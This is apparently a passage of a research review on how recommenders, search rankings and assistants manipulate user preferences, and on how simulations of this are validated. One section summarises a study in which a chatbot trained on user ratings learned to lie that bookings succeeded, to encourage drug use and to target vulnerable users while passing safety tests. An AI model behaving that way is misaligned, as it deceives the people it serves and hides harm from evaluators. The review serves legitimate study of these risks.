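### Separating manipulation from understanding

If a new algorithm gets more clicks, it may understand users better or it may be better at exploiting them. Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called Mirror to tell the two apart. It has four stages:

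1. Show each simulated user every item on its own, and record the probability of a click. This is the user's initial preference, free of any influence from other items.
2. Collect training data from two strategies, one that ranks items by initial preference and one that tries to get as many clicks as possible, mixed in varying proportions.
3. Train ordinary recommendation algorithms on the data and let them interact with the users.
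4. Measure the click rate and the share of clicks that go to the users' initial favourites.

An algorithm that understands people better should get more clicks on their favourites. If it gets more clicks overall but a smaller share of them on favourites, Zhu and colleagues count this as manipulation. Their manipulation score is

exp(max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C₀ + C), 0})

where F is the favourites' share of clicks, C is the click rate, and F₀ and C₀ are the same quantities when the items are in order of initial preference. A score of 1 means no manipulation.

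One way to get such clicks is to add a decoy. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller compares a fast, expensive option (time 0.1, price 0.8) with a slow, cheap one (time 0.8, price 0.2). The fast option is slightly better overall. If the traveller considers only these two, the paper's formula gives a 39% chance of picking the fast option and a 35% chance of picking the slow one. The decoy is a third option that is slower than both and costs 0.4. It is worse than the slow, cheap option on both time and price, which makes that option look good by comparison. With the decoy added, the chance of picking the fast option falls to 24%, while the chance of picking the slow one falls only to 33%.

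To get closer to real behaviour, Zhu and colleagues also used a neural network that had learned to imitate clicks in the logs of a search engine. With an equal mix of training data, the results for 35,000 queries were as follows:

| Ranking | Click rate | Clicks on favourites | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
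| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| Order that gets the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

SetRank accounts for how the items on a page affect each other, while DeepFM and LambdaFM score each item separately. Zhu and colleagues argue that algorithms like SetRank are better at learning manipulation from their training data. The comparison with DeepFM supports this, but LambdaFM has the highest score of the three.

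The training data had a clearer effect. All three algorithms behaved more like the click-maximising strategy when more of their training data came from it. This suggests that if a bookshop switched off a hidden bonus but retrained its recommender on old records, part of the bonus's effect could remain.

These scores come from single pages, so they show that the order of a list can distort choices, and say nothing about whether preferences change. For that, Zhu and colleagues have a separate measure, which compares a user's ranked list of favourites before and after a series of recommendations:

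preference shift = 1 − (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × overlap(d)

Here overlap(d) is the share of the top d items that the two lists have in common, and the sum runs over every depth d. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how much the lower places count. If only a user's first and second favourites swap places, the shift is 0.5 with p = 0.5 and 0.1 with p = 0.9.

They applied this measure to a network that imitates players of games made by the company NetEase. A system trained to maximise clicks produced a shift of 0.77, while a system that always ranked items by the players' initial preferences produced a shift of 0.65. Most of the measured shift therefore happened without any attempt to maximise clicks. Six standard algorithms scored between 0.756 and 0.769. Versions that took account of recent clicks scored only about 0.01 higher than versions that didn't.

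Zhu and colleagues conclude from these experiments that "real users" can be manipulated. This overstates the evidence, because the users were networks fitted to records of real clicks, and no person's preferences were measured. The benchmark also assumes that what people click on reflects their preferences at that moment, so it cannot distinguish choice from preference. It counts any change in preference that brings in more clicks or sales as manipulation, even if the change is welcome.

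### Chatbots trained on user feedback

The same incentive can arise when a company trains a chatbot on its users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they retrained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

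The model was almost entirely harmless at first but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings tested. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, told people that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views. The fourth setting is the most relevant to preferences. Its users are undecided about something risky, such as whether to try smoking, and give better ratings later if they go ahead and enjoy it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

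In a further experiment on therapy-like conversations, only some users would reward harmful advice. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If a recommender shifted 2% of its users by half the length of a preference scale and left the rest unchanged, the average shift would be only 1% of the scale.

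Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The simulated users made this targeting easier than it would be with real people. The instructions for creating the vulnerable users asked for traits that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, so the text always contained signs of their vulnerability. Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting, but reply that it only has to be realistic for a small minority, because the model can learn from that few. This is a fair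 answer about whether such targeting could happen, but it leaves open how well a model could find vulnerable people who don't show such signs, and whether any of them would still want to smoke a month later.

### Invented users

The main objection to all this work is that the researchers decided how their users would change, then found systems that took advantage of those changes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides models of changing preferences into those taken from existing theories and those learned from data, and puts Carroll and colleagues' model in the second group. Their network did learn from data, but that data came from simulated users whose behaviour followed a theory.

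The simulations' rules for how users change also contradict each other. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that a post from the other side makes partisans favour their own side more. In Sparr's model, the effect depends on how far the post is from the user's own position. In Davidson and Ye's, a strongly opposed user hardly watches the post and barely changes position. A system that learned to polarise people in one of these simulations could easily fail to do so in another.

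Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that they wanted to know whether a learning system would exploit polarisation if it were possible, not to model polarisation in detail. They add that they took the basic effect from research on real social media users. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that they can't guarantee the same results with real people. They argue that because the method never uses the true rule, a company could apply it to its own records. Sparr calls the thesis's results "not empirical" but expects simulations to become nearly perfect as companies collect more data, though this wouldn't make the present results more reliable.

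The first reply seems right, for a limited claim. If recommendations change what people click on, and the reward covers a long enough period, a good enough learner will tend to find that change and use it, whatever its direction. This doesn't depend on any one rule being correct, but the size and direction of the shift depend entirely on the rule, so none of the figures above is an estimate for real users.

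Even the limited claim assumes that the system can detect its own influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans made this easy by using a very small problem and an algorithm that provably converges on the best strategy. Sparr's two manipulative systems each needed a million practice runs. Real users' tastes probably change slowly and their clicks are noisy, which would make influence harder to detect. Sparr describes a technique by Mladenov and colleagues that could help, in which the system repeats the same kind of recommendation several times so that small effects add up to a measurable one.

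Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" represent only what drives behaviour in the moment, which is roughly the first layer. Most of the other simulations also model only this layer. Sparr's simulated users have political beliefs, but each belief is a single number that any post can move.

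Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model which accurately predicts people's behaviour would deserve some confidence, even though nobody can check their preferences directly. This is a sensible first test, but a model could pass it for the wrong reason. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that temporarily changed what people saw. It attributes the lasting change in their feeds to the recommender, which had learned more about them from their responses. In such a case, people's clicks can keep changing even if their tastes don't.

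## Language-model users and the validation of simulations

In most of the simulations described so far, programmers specified how users choose and how their tastes change. Researchers can now use a language model instead, giving it a description of a person and a page of recommendations and having it respond as that person. But it's hard to know whether its responses resemble those of real people, and they may reflect the many descriptions in its training text of how people are supposed to behave.

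### Users made of text

Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *SimUSER*, built simulated users that run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each one stands in for a real person from a dataset of ratings, and works as follows:

1. Persona: the model reads a sample of the person's history and proposes five possible personas, each with an age, an occupation and a personality. The program keeps the persona that rates the person's own items highest compared with other people's items. It also tells the model how picky to be, based on the person's average rating.
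2. Memory: the program turns past ratings into sentences, such as a note that the user liked a certain film and gave it a 5. It adds new entries as the user browses, and looks up the most relevant ones before each decision.
3. Page: a prompt shows four films. The model decides which to watch, then checks whether its decision contradicts the persona.
4. Response: the model rates each film it "watched" from 1 to 5 and describes its feelings. It then goes to another page, clicks on an item for details or leaves.

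A thousand such users cost about $13 to run. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses a similar design and writes the choice as a formula, which in plain notation is

(item, reason) = LLM(prompt(profile, memory, list))

Only the prompt changes from one page to the next, not the language model itself, so a preference shift in one of these users is a change in the model's answers after the program has added more text to the prompt. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that such agents typically keep nothing between sessions and it is unclear whether they develop anything like human preferences.

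Language models also tend to be too agreeable. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), real users responded positively less than 10% of the time, and models such as Gemini-3-Flash overestimated engagement by 40–60%. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a user as very active makes the model accept items that don't suit the user's tastes in order to keep browsing. Simulated users like these would probably also accept promoted items too readily, making a hidden priority look more effective than it is.

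### The SimUSER exposure test

Bougie and Watanabe also tested whether biased recommendations change their simulated users' tastes. The recommender showed 50 users only action and horror films. After 5, 20 and 50 pages (20, 80 and 200 films, at the usual four per page), the users rated 500 randomly selected films, and the program recorded the average rating for each genre.

Ratings tended to rise for action and horror, the two over-shown genres, particularly after page 20. Genres very different from these generally got lower ratings. Bougie and Watanabe show the averages on a heat map but don't discuss how large the changes were. They conclude that their language-model users can replicate the exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, although they want further validation on other datasets.

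This test is more informative than counting the books on a reader's record, as the book-recommender model does. No formula required these users' ratings to rise, so they could have become bored with horror and rated it lower.

The paper describes no comparison group that saw 50 pages of ordinary recommendations, and no ratings from before the first page. The users probably didn't just become more generous over time, because the ratings of some genres fell. A more serious problem is that by page 50, the memory contains many action and horror films that the user chose to watch. When the user rates another horror film, the program looks up similar entries, and the model may infer that this person is a horror fan. A recommender makes the same inference from a user profile, and it can be wrong about a person's taste. The model's inference would also explain why the ratings of other genres fell,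 which the exposure effect doesn't predict on its own.

The model may also be repeating its training text, which surely includes many descriptions of the exposure effect, because psychologists have written about it since the 1960s. Bougie and Watanabe acknowledge that they can't explain their users' behaviour, and suggest the training text as a possible reason. Such a model might still predict people well. But if it is drawing on the psychology literature, its agreement with that literature isn't independent evidence that the effect exists, let alone that it applies to film genres.

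One way to investigate this is to try other language models. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four models play social media users who scrolled through five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in every feed. Afterwards, the models rated that post and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The differences between repeated and new posts, estimated from about 336,000 ratings, were as follows:

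| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Interest is probably the closest of these to taste, and repetition raised it in two models and lowered it in the other two. All four models were presumably trained on text about the exposure effect, so such training isn't enough to produce it. The SimUSER result could easily depend on the choice of model, although repeating one post is different from showing many films of one genre, and Bouleimen and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o-mini. Bougie and Watanabe compared five models on how well they predicted ratings, but don't report comparing them on the exposure test.

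### Checking a simulation against people

The most basic check is calibration, which means setting a simulation's parameters so that its output matches observed data. Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) did not calibrate their simulation in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*. They couldn't find published figures for quantities such as the share of misinformation online, so they relied on their own perception. They ran the simulation five times with 200 users and argued that it gave some realistic insight because the results were plausible. Fake news started with an engagement score of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for real news, so it isn't surprising that ranking by popularity spread more fake news.

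Another check is to compare simulated users with real people's past behaviour. Bougie and Watanabe gave each simulated user 20 films and asked which ones its real counterpart had watched. When the person had watched half of them, the answers were 79% accurate. When the person had watched only one in ten, accuracy fell to 68%, although a simulated user that rejected every film would have scored 90%. The second version is closer to real browsing, where people pass over most of what they see.

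A simulation should also predict outcomes that the researchers didn't use to build it. SimUSER predicted held-out film ratings with a typical error of half a star, but the errors were larger for films that the language model didn't know. A more impressive check compared its predictions of how many pages people would visit with records of 55 real experiments with food recommendations. Its predictions matched the results better than those of two earlier simulators. When Bougie and Watanabe used SimUSER to choose a recommender's settings, the average number of pages visited rose from 3.21 to 3.87.

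This is good evidence that SimUSER can predict engagement, but not evidence about the exposure test, because people can visit more pages without any change in what they like.

Sensitivity analysis can expose a result that depends on one arbitrary number, but not an error that every version of the simulation shares. Replication with a second language model has a similar limit, since both models may make the same error. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the answers with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, so they were often wrong in the same direction, and their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

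Comparisons between countries were somewhat more accurate, with an average error of 17 percentage points, compared with 20 for the share of people choosing an answer. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out in these comparisons. Zerhoudi also used real answers from seven countries to estimate this constant error and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points.

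The effect of a hidden priority is also a comparison, so some errors would cancel there too. Suppose real readers rate romances at 3.0 stars after the benchmark ranking and 3.1 after the hidden priority, while simulated readers give 3.6 and 3.9. Comparing the two rankings removes the 0.6 stars by which simulated readers are too generous under both. But the estimated effect is still 0.3 stars instead of 0.1, because simulated readers respond too strongly to exposure. If every language model exaggerated that response, running the simulation on six of them wouldn't reveal the error.

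### A worked case from X

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) takes these checks much further in a September 2026 simulation of X's main feed. Its simulated users are statistical models rather than language models, but the same methods apply.

Li and Gao rebuilt the scoring stage that X published in 2023, which gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Under that formula, a post can score well on likes and reposts alone. They compared the formula with rules that hold a post back unless the system also predicts replies or quotes, which take more thought.

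The data came from 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. Li and Gao calibrated three parameters: the share of posts that get any engagement, the exposure of a typical post, and how unevenly engagement is spread. They chose values that reproduced three features of real reply counts, then kept those values fixed while they changed the scoring rule. The simulation compared with the real records as follows:

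| Quantity | Observed | Simulated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the post that starts a conversation | 8.20 | 8.88 | +8% |
| Total engagement | 17.89 | 15.98 | −11% |
| Replies as a share of engagement | 0.097 | 0.099 | +2% |
| Hours until replies peak | 1.66 | 1.51 | −9% |
| Average exposure of low-credibility posts, relative to high-credibility ones | 0.334 | 0.372 | +11% |
| Share of exposure going to the top 10% of posts | 98.1% | 82.5% | −15.6 points |

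Here, a post's credibility means the credibility of the websites it links to. The match on replies is weak evidence of accuracy, because the simulation was calibrated to produce it. None of the first four differences is statistically significant, but this is also weak evidence, since a small or noisy sample can hide a large error. Zerhoudi applies a stricter rule, setting the largest acceptable error in advance and accepting an estimate only if its whole 95% confidence interval falls within that limit.

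The last two rows are a better check because Li and Gao didn't calibrate the simulation to impressions, the number of times X showed a post. The simulated ratio between low- and high-credibility posts is close to the real one, but the less popular 90% of posts get 17.5% of the exposure in the simulation and only 1.9% in reality. So the simulation seems better at comparing groups of posts than at predicting what happens to an ordinary post.

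The most effective new rule reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts, relative to high-credibility ones, by about 38 exposures per post, with a standard error of 5. Halving the weight on replies slightly increased it. The direction of the results stayed the same in 46 variations of the ranking model, the training data and the number of users. Li and Gao call the reduction narrowing a gap, which is a little misleading, because low-credibility posts already got only a third as many impressions on average as high-credibility ones. They also report that the rule failed to do more to hold back posts whose individual claims were misleading.

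All the comparisons with real records use the old scoring rule, so they don't show that the simulation is right about a new one. X later cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5, and the simulation predicts this had almost no effect on the credibility gap. Records from before and after the change could test that prediction, and Li and Gao suggest auditing such past changes. But the simulated users' characteristics are fixed, so even a perfect result would validate the simulation only for exposure, not for preferences.

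### Simulation as evidence for regulators

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators a reason to be interested in such models. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains that Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with more than 45 million EU users to regularly assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and people's wellbeing. CORDIS's *A deeper understanding of online social platforms* describes TWON, an EU-funded project that builds digital copies of social networks because there is no agreed method for estimating what a change to a platform's design would do.

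van Drunen, Helberger and colleagues (2026), in *Using agent-based simulations to anticipate risks and mitigation measures in platform governance*, interviewed 18 regulators to clarify when they could rely on agent-based models. They conclude that the models have significant potential as a complement to other evidence in risk assessments. The main advantage is that regulators and researchers can explore a design change more easily and ethically than by testing it on people, and without depending on the platform. Interactive scenarios can also make abstract processes concrete.

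That independence has limits. Li and Gao could check their simulation only because X had published its code and shows how many impressions each post gets. A regulator investigating a hidden priority may not know the rule, but it could simulate several possible priorities, work out what traces each would leave in a platform's records, and ask for those records. A vivid scenario may also persuade people more than the evidence justifies, so van Drunen and colleagues seem right to treat simulation as one source among several.

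*Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) recommends that platforms simulate a new rule before introducing it, then audit the results to see whether the predicted responses occurred. A company could also use these tools to steer its users. Bougie and Watanabe warn that simulated users could be used to influence people by consistently promoting certain content. For example, a bookshop could use them to look for the largest hidden bonus its customers would tolerate.

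### Measuring taste outside the recommender

None of these checks compares a simulated change in taste with a real one. To make that comparison, researchers would need to measure the same people's tastes several times, using a test that the recommender can't influence. For example, readers could rate short descriptions of unfamiliar books from many genres, shown in random order and without predicted ratings, and the recommender would never receive their answers. The Goodreads records behind the book-recommender model contain no such measurements, but randomised experiments with people could collect them.

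The researchers would randomly give readers either the benchmark ranking or the one with the hidden priority, and test both groups beforehand, at the end and some weeks later. The benchmark group's results would show how much people's answers vary between tests without the hidden priority.

The researchers could calibrate the simulation on half of the readers in each group and test whether it predicts the later answers of the rest. With language-model users, they would give the model each person's first test and a record of what the recommender showed them, then have it answer the later tests as that person would. Its predictions should at least be more accurate than assuming that nobody's taste changes.

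Suppose the priority raises the remaining readers' ratings of romances by 0.07 stars more than the benchmark does, while the simulation predicts 0.20. The error is 0.13 stars, and the researchers decided beforehand to accept no more than 0.05. With a standard error of 0.03, the 95% confidence interval for the error runs from about 0.07 to 0.19, and the simulation fails, even though it predicted the direction correctly. With a standard error of 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.23, and the researchers would need more readers to decide.

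## Randomised experiments with people

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some people to a recommender with a hidden priority and then measured all participants' preferences weeks later. In the closest experiments, researchers secretly altered the predicted ratings people saw, the order of their search results or the ranking of their social media feeds. In the rating and search experiments, people's answers usually moved in the intended direction, but the researchers measured them within minutes.

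### Altered ratings

A recommender that displays its predictions can covertly prioritise items by altering those predictions as well as the order in which it lists the items. For example, a bookshop could show a predicted rating of 4.5 stars for a romance when its system predicts 3.5.

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested how predicted ratings affect people's opinions of films they have already rated. People who rated a film again without seeing a prediction were highly consistent. When the screen showed a "prediction" one star above or below a person's original rating, the new rating tended to move in the same direction.

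This looks like anchoring, the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, and the number it landed on affected their estimates of quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper, asked whether anchoring also affects people who have only just experienced something. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. For some, the screen described the recommender as being in its early stages and its prediction as tentative. The average ratings were as follows:

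| Prediction shown | Rating after seeing 4.5 | Rating after seeing 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a "tentative" system | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars. The difference of 0.70 is about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for showing people a single number.

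The second experiment used a real recommender and another 197 people, who watched a show that was new to them. Some saw the system's prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. Ratings were 0.52 stars higher in the group shown raised predictions than in the group shown lowered ones, after allowing for the real predictions. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that were wrong by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. Each star added to the prediction raised their ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect varied a lot between people, and a few tended to shift their ratings away from the prediction.

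At these rates, a shop that secretly added half a star to a romance novel's predicted rating could expect readers to rate the book about 0.1 to 0.2 stars higher. The shop's recommender would then look more accurate than it was. Suppose a reader would have given the book 3.5 stars, sees a prediction of 4.5, and gives it 3.85. The shop records an error of 0.65 stars, although its prediction was a full star too high.

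### Taste or reporting

People who saw the prediction only after watching the episode can't have enjoyed it more or less because of the prediction, but their ratings still differed by 0.55 stars. The experiment found no significant difference between showing the prediction before and after the episode. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably operates while people are deciding on a rating. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the experiment doesn't rule out a further effect on enjoyment when the prediction came first.

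The 2013 journal article on this work, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, nevertheless describes the effect as one on "constructed preference". On this view, people often have no exact opinion until someone asks for one. If so, participants may have had no true rating of 3.2 stars for the prediction to distort.

That is a reasonable view of ratings, but people's tastes also affect what they do later, when they can no longer see the prediction. Someone who gave the sitcom an extra half star might be no more likely to watch a second episode. The experiments didn't test this, or whether giving a high rating makes people fonder of a show afterwards, as choosing something sometimes does.

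A talk abstract, ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, reports that recommendations also change people's willingness to pay. This makes it less likely that people rate things just to be agreeable. But a price is also a number, so anchoring could affect it too. A better test would let people choose between another episode of the same sitcom and something else, with no predictions on the screen.

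The 2013 article also says that the effect depends on how reliable the recommender seems. The evidence for this in the workshop paper is thin. The "tentative" label reduced the difference in ratings from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, but the reduction of 0.45 has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so it could easily be chance. (The paper also gives the remaining effect as 0.16 standard deviations, while its own averages imply about 0.27.)

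### Biased search rankings

Ratings experiments change the number shown next to an item but not the order of the items. The best-known experiments on order are about elections. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, tested whether biased search results could change the voting preferences of 4,556 undecided voters.

Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and said how they would vote. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, which offered 30 real results on five pages, and answered the same questions again. In the first four experiments, every group could reach the same 30 web pages. The groups differed only in the order of the results, which favoured one candidate, the other or neither.

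The main measure is "vote manipulation power", or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the biased groups who would vote for the favoured candidate before the search, and x′ is the number afterwards. The published counts also give the more familiar change in vote share:

| Participants | Election | VMP | Favoured candidate's share | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
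| 102 in San Diego | Australia, 2010 | 48.4% | 46% → 68% | 75% |
| 102 in San Diego | Australia, 2010 | 63.3% | 44% → 72% | 85% |
| 102 in San Diego | Australia, 2010 | 36.7% | 44% → 60% | 100% |
| 2,100 across the US | Australia, 2010 | 37.1% | 50% → 69% | 91% |
| 2,150 in India | India, 2014 | 10.6% | 34% → 37% | 99.5% |

VMP is the increase in a candidate's supporters as a percentage of the supporters they had to begin with. If 10 people out of 100 favour a candidate and another 10 join them, VMP is 100%. If 50 out of 100 favour the candidate and another 10 join, VMP is 20%, although vote share rises by 10 percentage points in both cases. The VMP of 37.1% in the large American experiment therefore doesn't mean that 37% of people changed their vote.

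The first four experiments used an Australian election because Americans would know almost nothing about the candidates, so they tested how people form an opinion more than how they change one. The Indian participants were voting in a real election and knew the candidates well, and the favoured candidate gained only 3.6 percentage points. This result is probably the better guide to how a hidden priority affects people who already have some views, although 3.6 points could still decide a close election if every voter were undecided and the effect lasted.

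Epstein and Robertson report that the Indian VMP rises from 10.6% to 19.8% if they leave out 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. They argue that a search company could avoid showing biased results to such people, but the company would have to identify them in advance. Removing everyone who moved the other way will always make an effect look larger. The often-repeated claim that the shift can reach 80% in some groups has a similar weakness, because it comes from moderate Republicans, the most responsive of many overlapping groups in the American experiment.

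People's stated liking for the candidates changed, as well as their voting intentions. In the large American experiment, people rated the favoured candidate 0.5 to 0.9 points more likeable on a 10-point scale than the control group did, and the opponent 0.9 to 1.3 points less likeable. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), a later paper from Epstein's group, reports a much greater imbalance between the two changes. After an ordinary biased search, people's overall impression of the favoured candidate fell by 0.2 points and their impression of the opponent by 2.65.

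So a large part of this effect seems to come from reading bad things about the opponent. This makes the results harder to apply to a bookshop, since a list that puts romances first doesn't usually contain attacks on crime novels.

### Order or reading

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* is a close replication by Epstein's group and cites 15 earlier works as full or partial replications. Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on what people read, not only on which results come first.

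In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave 364 people ten search results on a question they had only mild opinions about, such as whether zoos should exist. Five results supported each side. The most biased ranking put all five for one side first, and the least biased ranking mixed the two sides. About 70% of people changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change was much the same under every ranking.

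Draws and colleagues suggest that people adopt the majority view among the results they examine. In Epstein and Robertson's first experiment, every result on the first page favoured the same candidate, so people who stopped there read only one side. When a single page showed five results for each side, people could see both sides.

However, their main test has a serious weakness because it used the size of each person's change and ignored its direction. Suppose half the people move one point up and half move one point down after the mixed ranking, while everyone moves one point towards the favoured side after the biased ranking. The average size is one point in both cases, so the test would find no effect. Draws and colleagues ignored direction because half of their rankings favoured supporters and half favoured opponents, so raw changes could have cancelled out. Measuring movement towards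 the favoured side would have prevented this without hiding a real effect.

In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), participants saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order. The bias of the ranking predicted changes in opinion only among participants who clicked on at least one result. This fits the idea that people have to read something before it can persuade them. However, this comparison isn't fully randomised, because participants chose whether to click after seeing the ranking, and those who clicked may already have been more open to persuasion.

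If reading changes preferences, one promoted romance among nine crime novels should change them much less than a first page full of romances, unless readers choose the promoted book because it is first and then read it.

### Repeated searches

A single search is little exposure compared with months of using a platform. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) therefore had some participants do three biased searches in a row. The data came from 528 undecided American voters in May 2016, with Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton as the candidates. Vote manipulation power (VMP) rose from 14.3% after the first search to 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third.

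Epstein, Newland and Tang call the effect of repetition additive, but each search added much less than the one before. The second added 5.9 percentage points and the third added 2.4, each about 40% of the previous gain. If that pattern continued, vote manipulation power would level off at around 24%. Three searches are too few to establish a pattern, but the results don't suggest that hundreds of biased searches would have hundreds of times the effect of one.

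The second and third searches didn't simply repeat the first, because they included new web pages that gave people more one-sided material to read. Participants also answered the same voting question four times, which may have led some of them to guess the experiment's purpose.

None of these search experiments shows that a change in preference lasted. Epstein and Robertson say they can't rule out a temporary effect, and note that attitude changes in the laboratory sometimes last only hours. They speculate that repeated exposure would make the changes stable, just as repeated advertising strengthens brand preferences. Ten years later, Epstein, Newland and Tang still describe duration as an open question. A short survey a month after the search would have helped to answer it.

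### Telling people about the bias

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on disclosure. The researchers repeated the search experiment with 3,600 people, mostly Americans, using the two main candidates in the 2015 British election. A third saw no alert, a third saw a banner naming the candidate the page favoured, and the rest saw the banner plus a label next to each result.

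| | No alert | Banner | Banner and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMP | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Gap between the two biased groups on an 11-point voting scale | 2.71 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| Showed awareness of the bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |

The banner reduced VMP by 43%, and the banner with labels reduced it by 65%. On the voting scale, the reductions were 37% and 72%. Clear disclosure therefore removed only part of the effect, whereas the book-recommender simulation is coded so that disclosure removes all of it for every informed reader.

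The labels seem to have helped because people used them. The first 15 results favoured one candidate and the last 15 favoured the other, and people who saw labels spent noticeably more time on the results near where the labels changed. A shop that clearly marked its promoted books might help readers in the same way, by showing them where the ordinary recommendations begin.

Some of the remaining effect may be reasonable, because a person can know that a page favours David Cameron and still find a good argument for him on it. The effect disappeared entirely only when the ranking alternated between the candidates, which removes the priority instead of disclosing it.

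The alerts may also have changed what people said more than what they thought. A banner announcing bias makes an experiment's purpose easy to guess, and some participants may have adjusted their answers to avoid looking gullible. A later survey without the banner would be a better test of whether disclosure protected their preferences.

Surprisingly, people in these experiments who noticed the bias without an alert moved further towards the favoured candidate. In the 2017 experiment, their VMP was 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for everyone else. Epstein and Robertson had suggested that noticing the bias might confirm to people that the favoured candidate was better. A simpler explanation is that the people who noticed had read more of the one-sided material. The researchers randomly assigned the alerts, but not who noticed the bias, so the effect of the alerts is much better evidence about what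 awareness does.

The awareness figures are too low. To avoid leading questions, the researchers asked whether anything about the search results had "bothered" people, then looked for words such as "biased" in their comments. By this test, fewer than a quarter of people counted as aware of the bias even when a banner told them about it. The 99.5% of Indian participants who "showed no awareness" may well include people who noticed the bias but didn't mind it or didn't bother to write about it.

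A "sponsored" label would probably achieve less than these alerts, because it marks an item as paid for without showing that the whole page favours one side or where to find the alternatives. The alerts still disclosed less than Susser and colleagues ask for, since they left out who had biased the ranking and why.

Another way to weaken the effect is to make people trust the ranking less. Epstein's 2023 written testimony to the US Senate, *America's Digital Shield*, describes an experiment that put the answers to simple factual questions at random positions in the search results. Biased political results then had less influence on the participants. This supports the idea that people follow a ranking partly because the top result is usually right, and can unlearn the habit if it stops being useful.

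### Assistants that favour one side

A search page shows people several options, but a voice or chat assistant may give only one answer, which leaves them less to compare it with. Epstein's group has tested this with a simulation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that gave biased answers to questions about candidates.

In one experiment, a single biased answer produced a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 43.8%, and 4.9% of people suspected bias. With six biased answers, 40.7% suspected bias, but VMP still rose to 65.8%.

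In the 2025 paper by Epstein, Newland and Tang, vote manipulation power (VMP) on the Alexa simulator rose from 72.1% to 98.6% over three rounds of biased answers, and about 20% of people in the biased groups reported noticing the bias. The experiment's design makes these figures less alarming. The participants were Americans judging Australian candidates, and apart from short biographies the assistant was their only source of information, so they had little reason to choose a candidate it did not favour.

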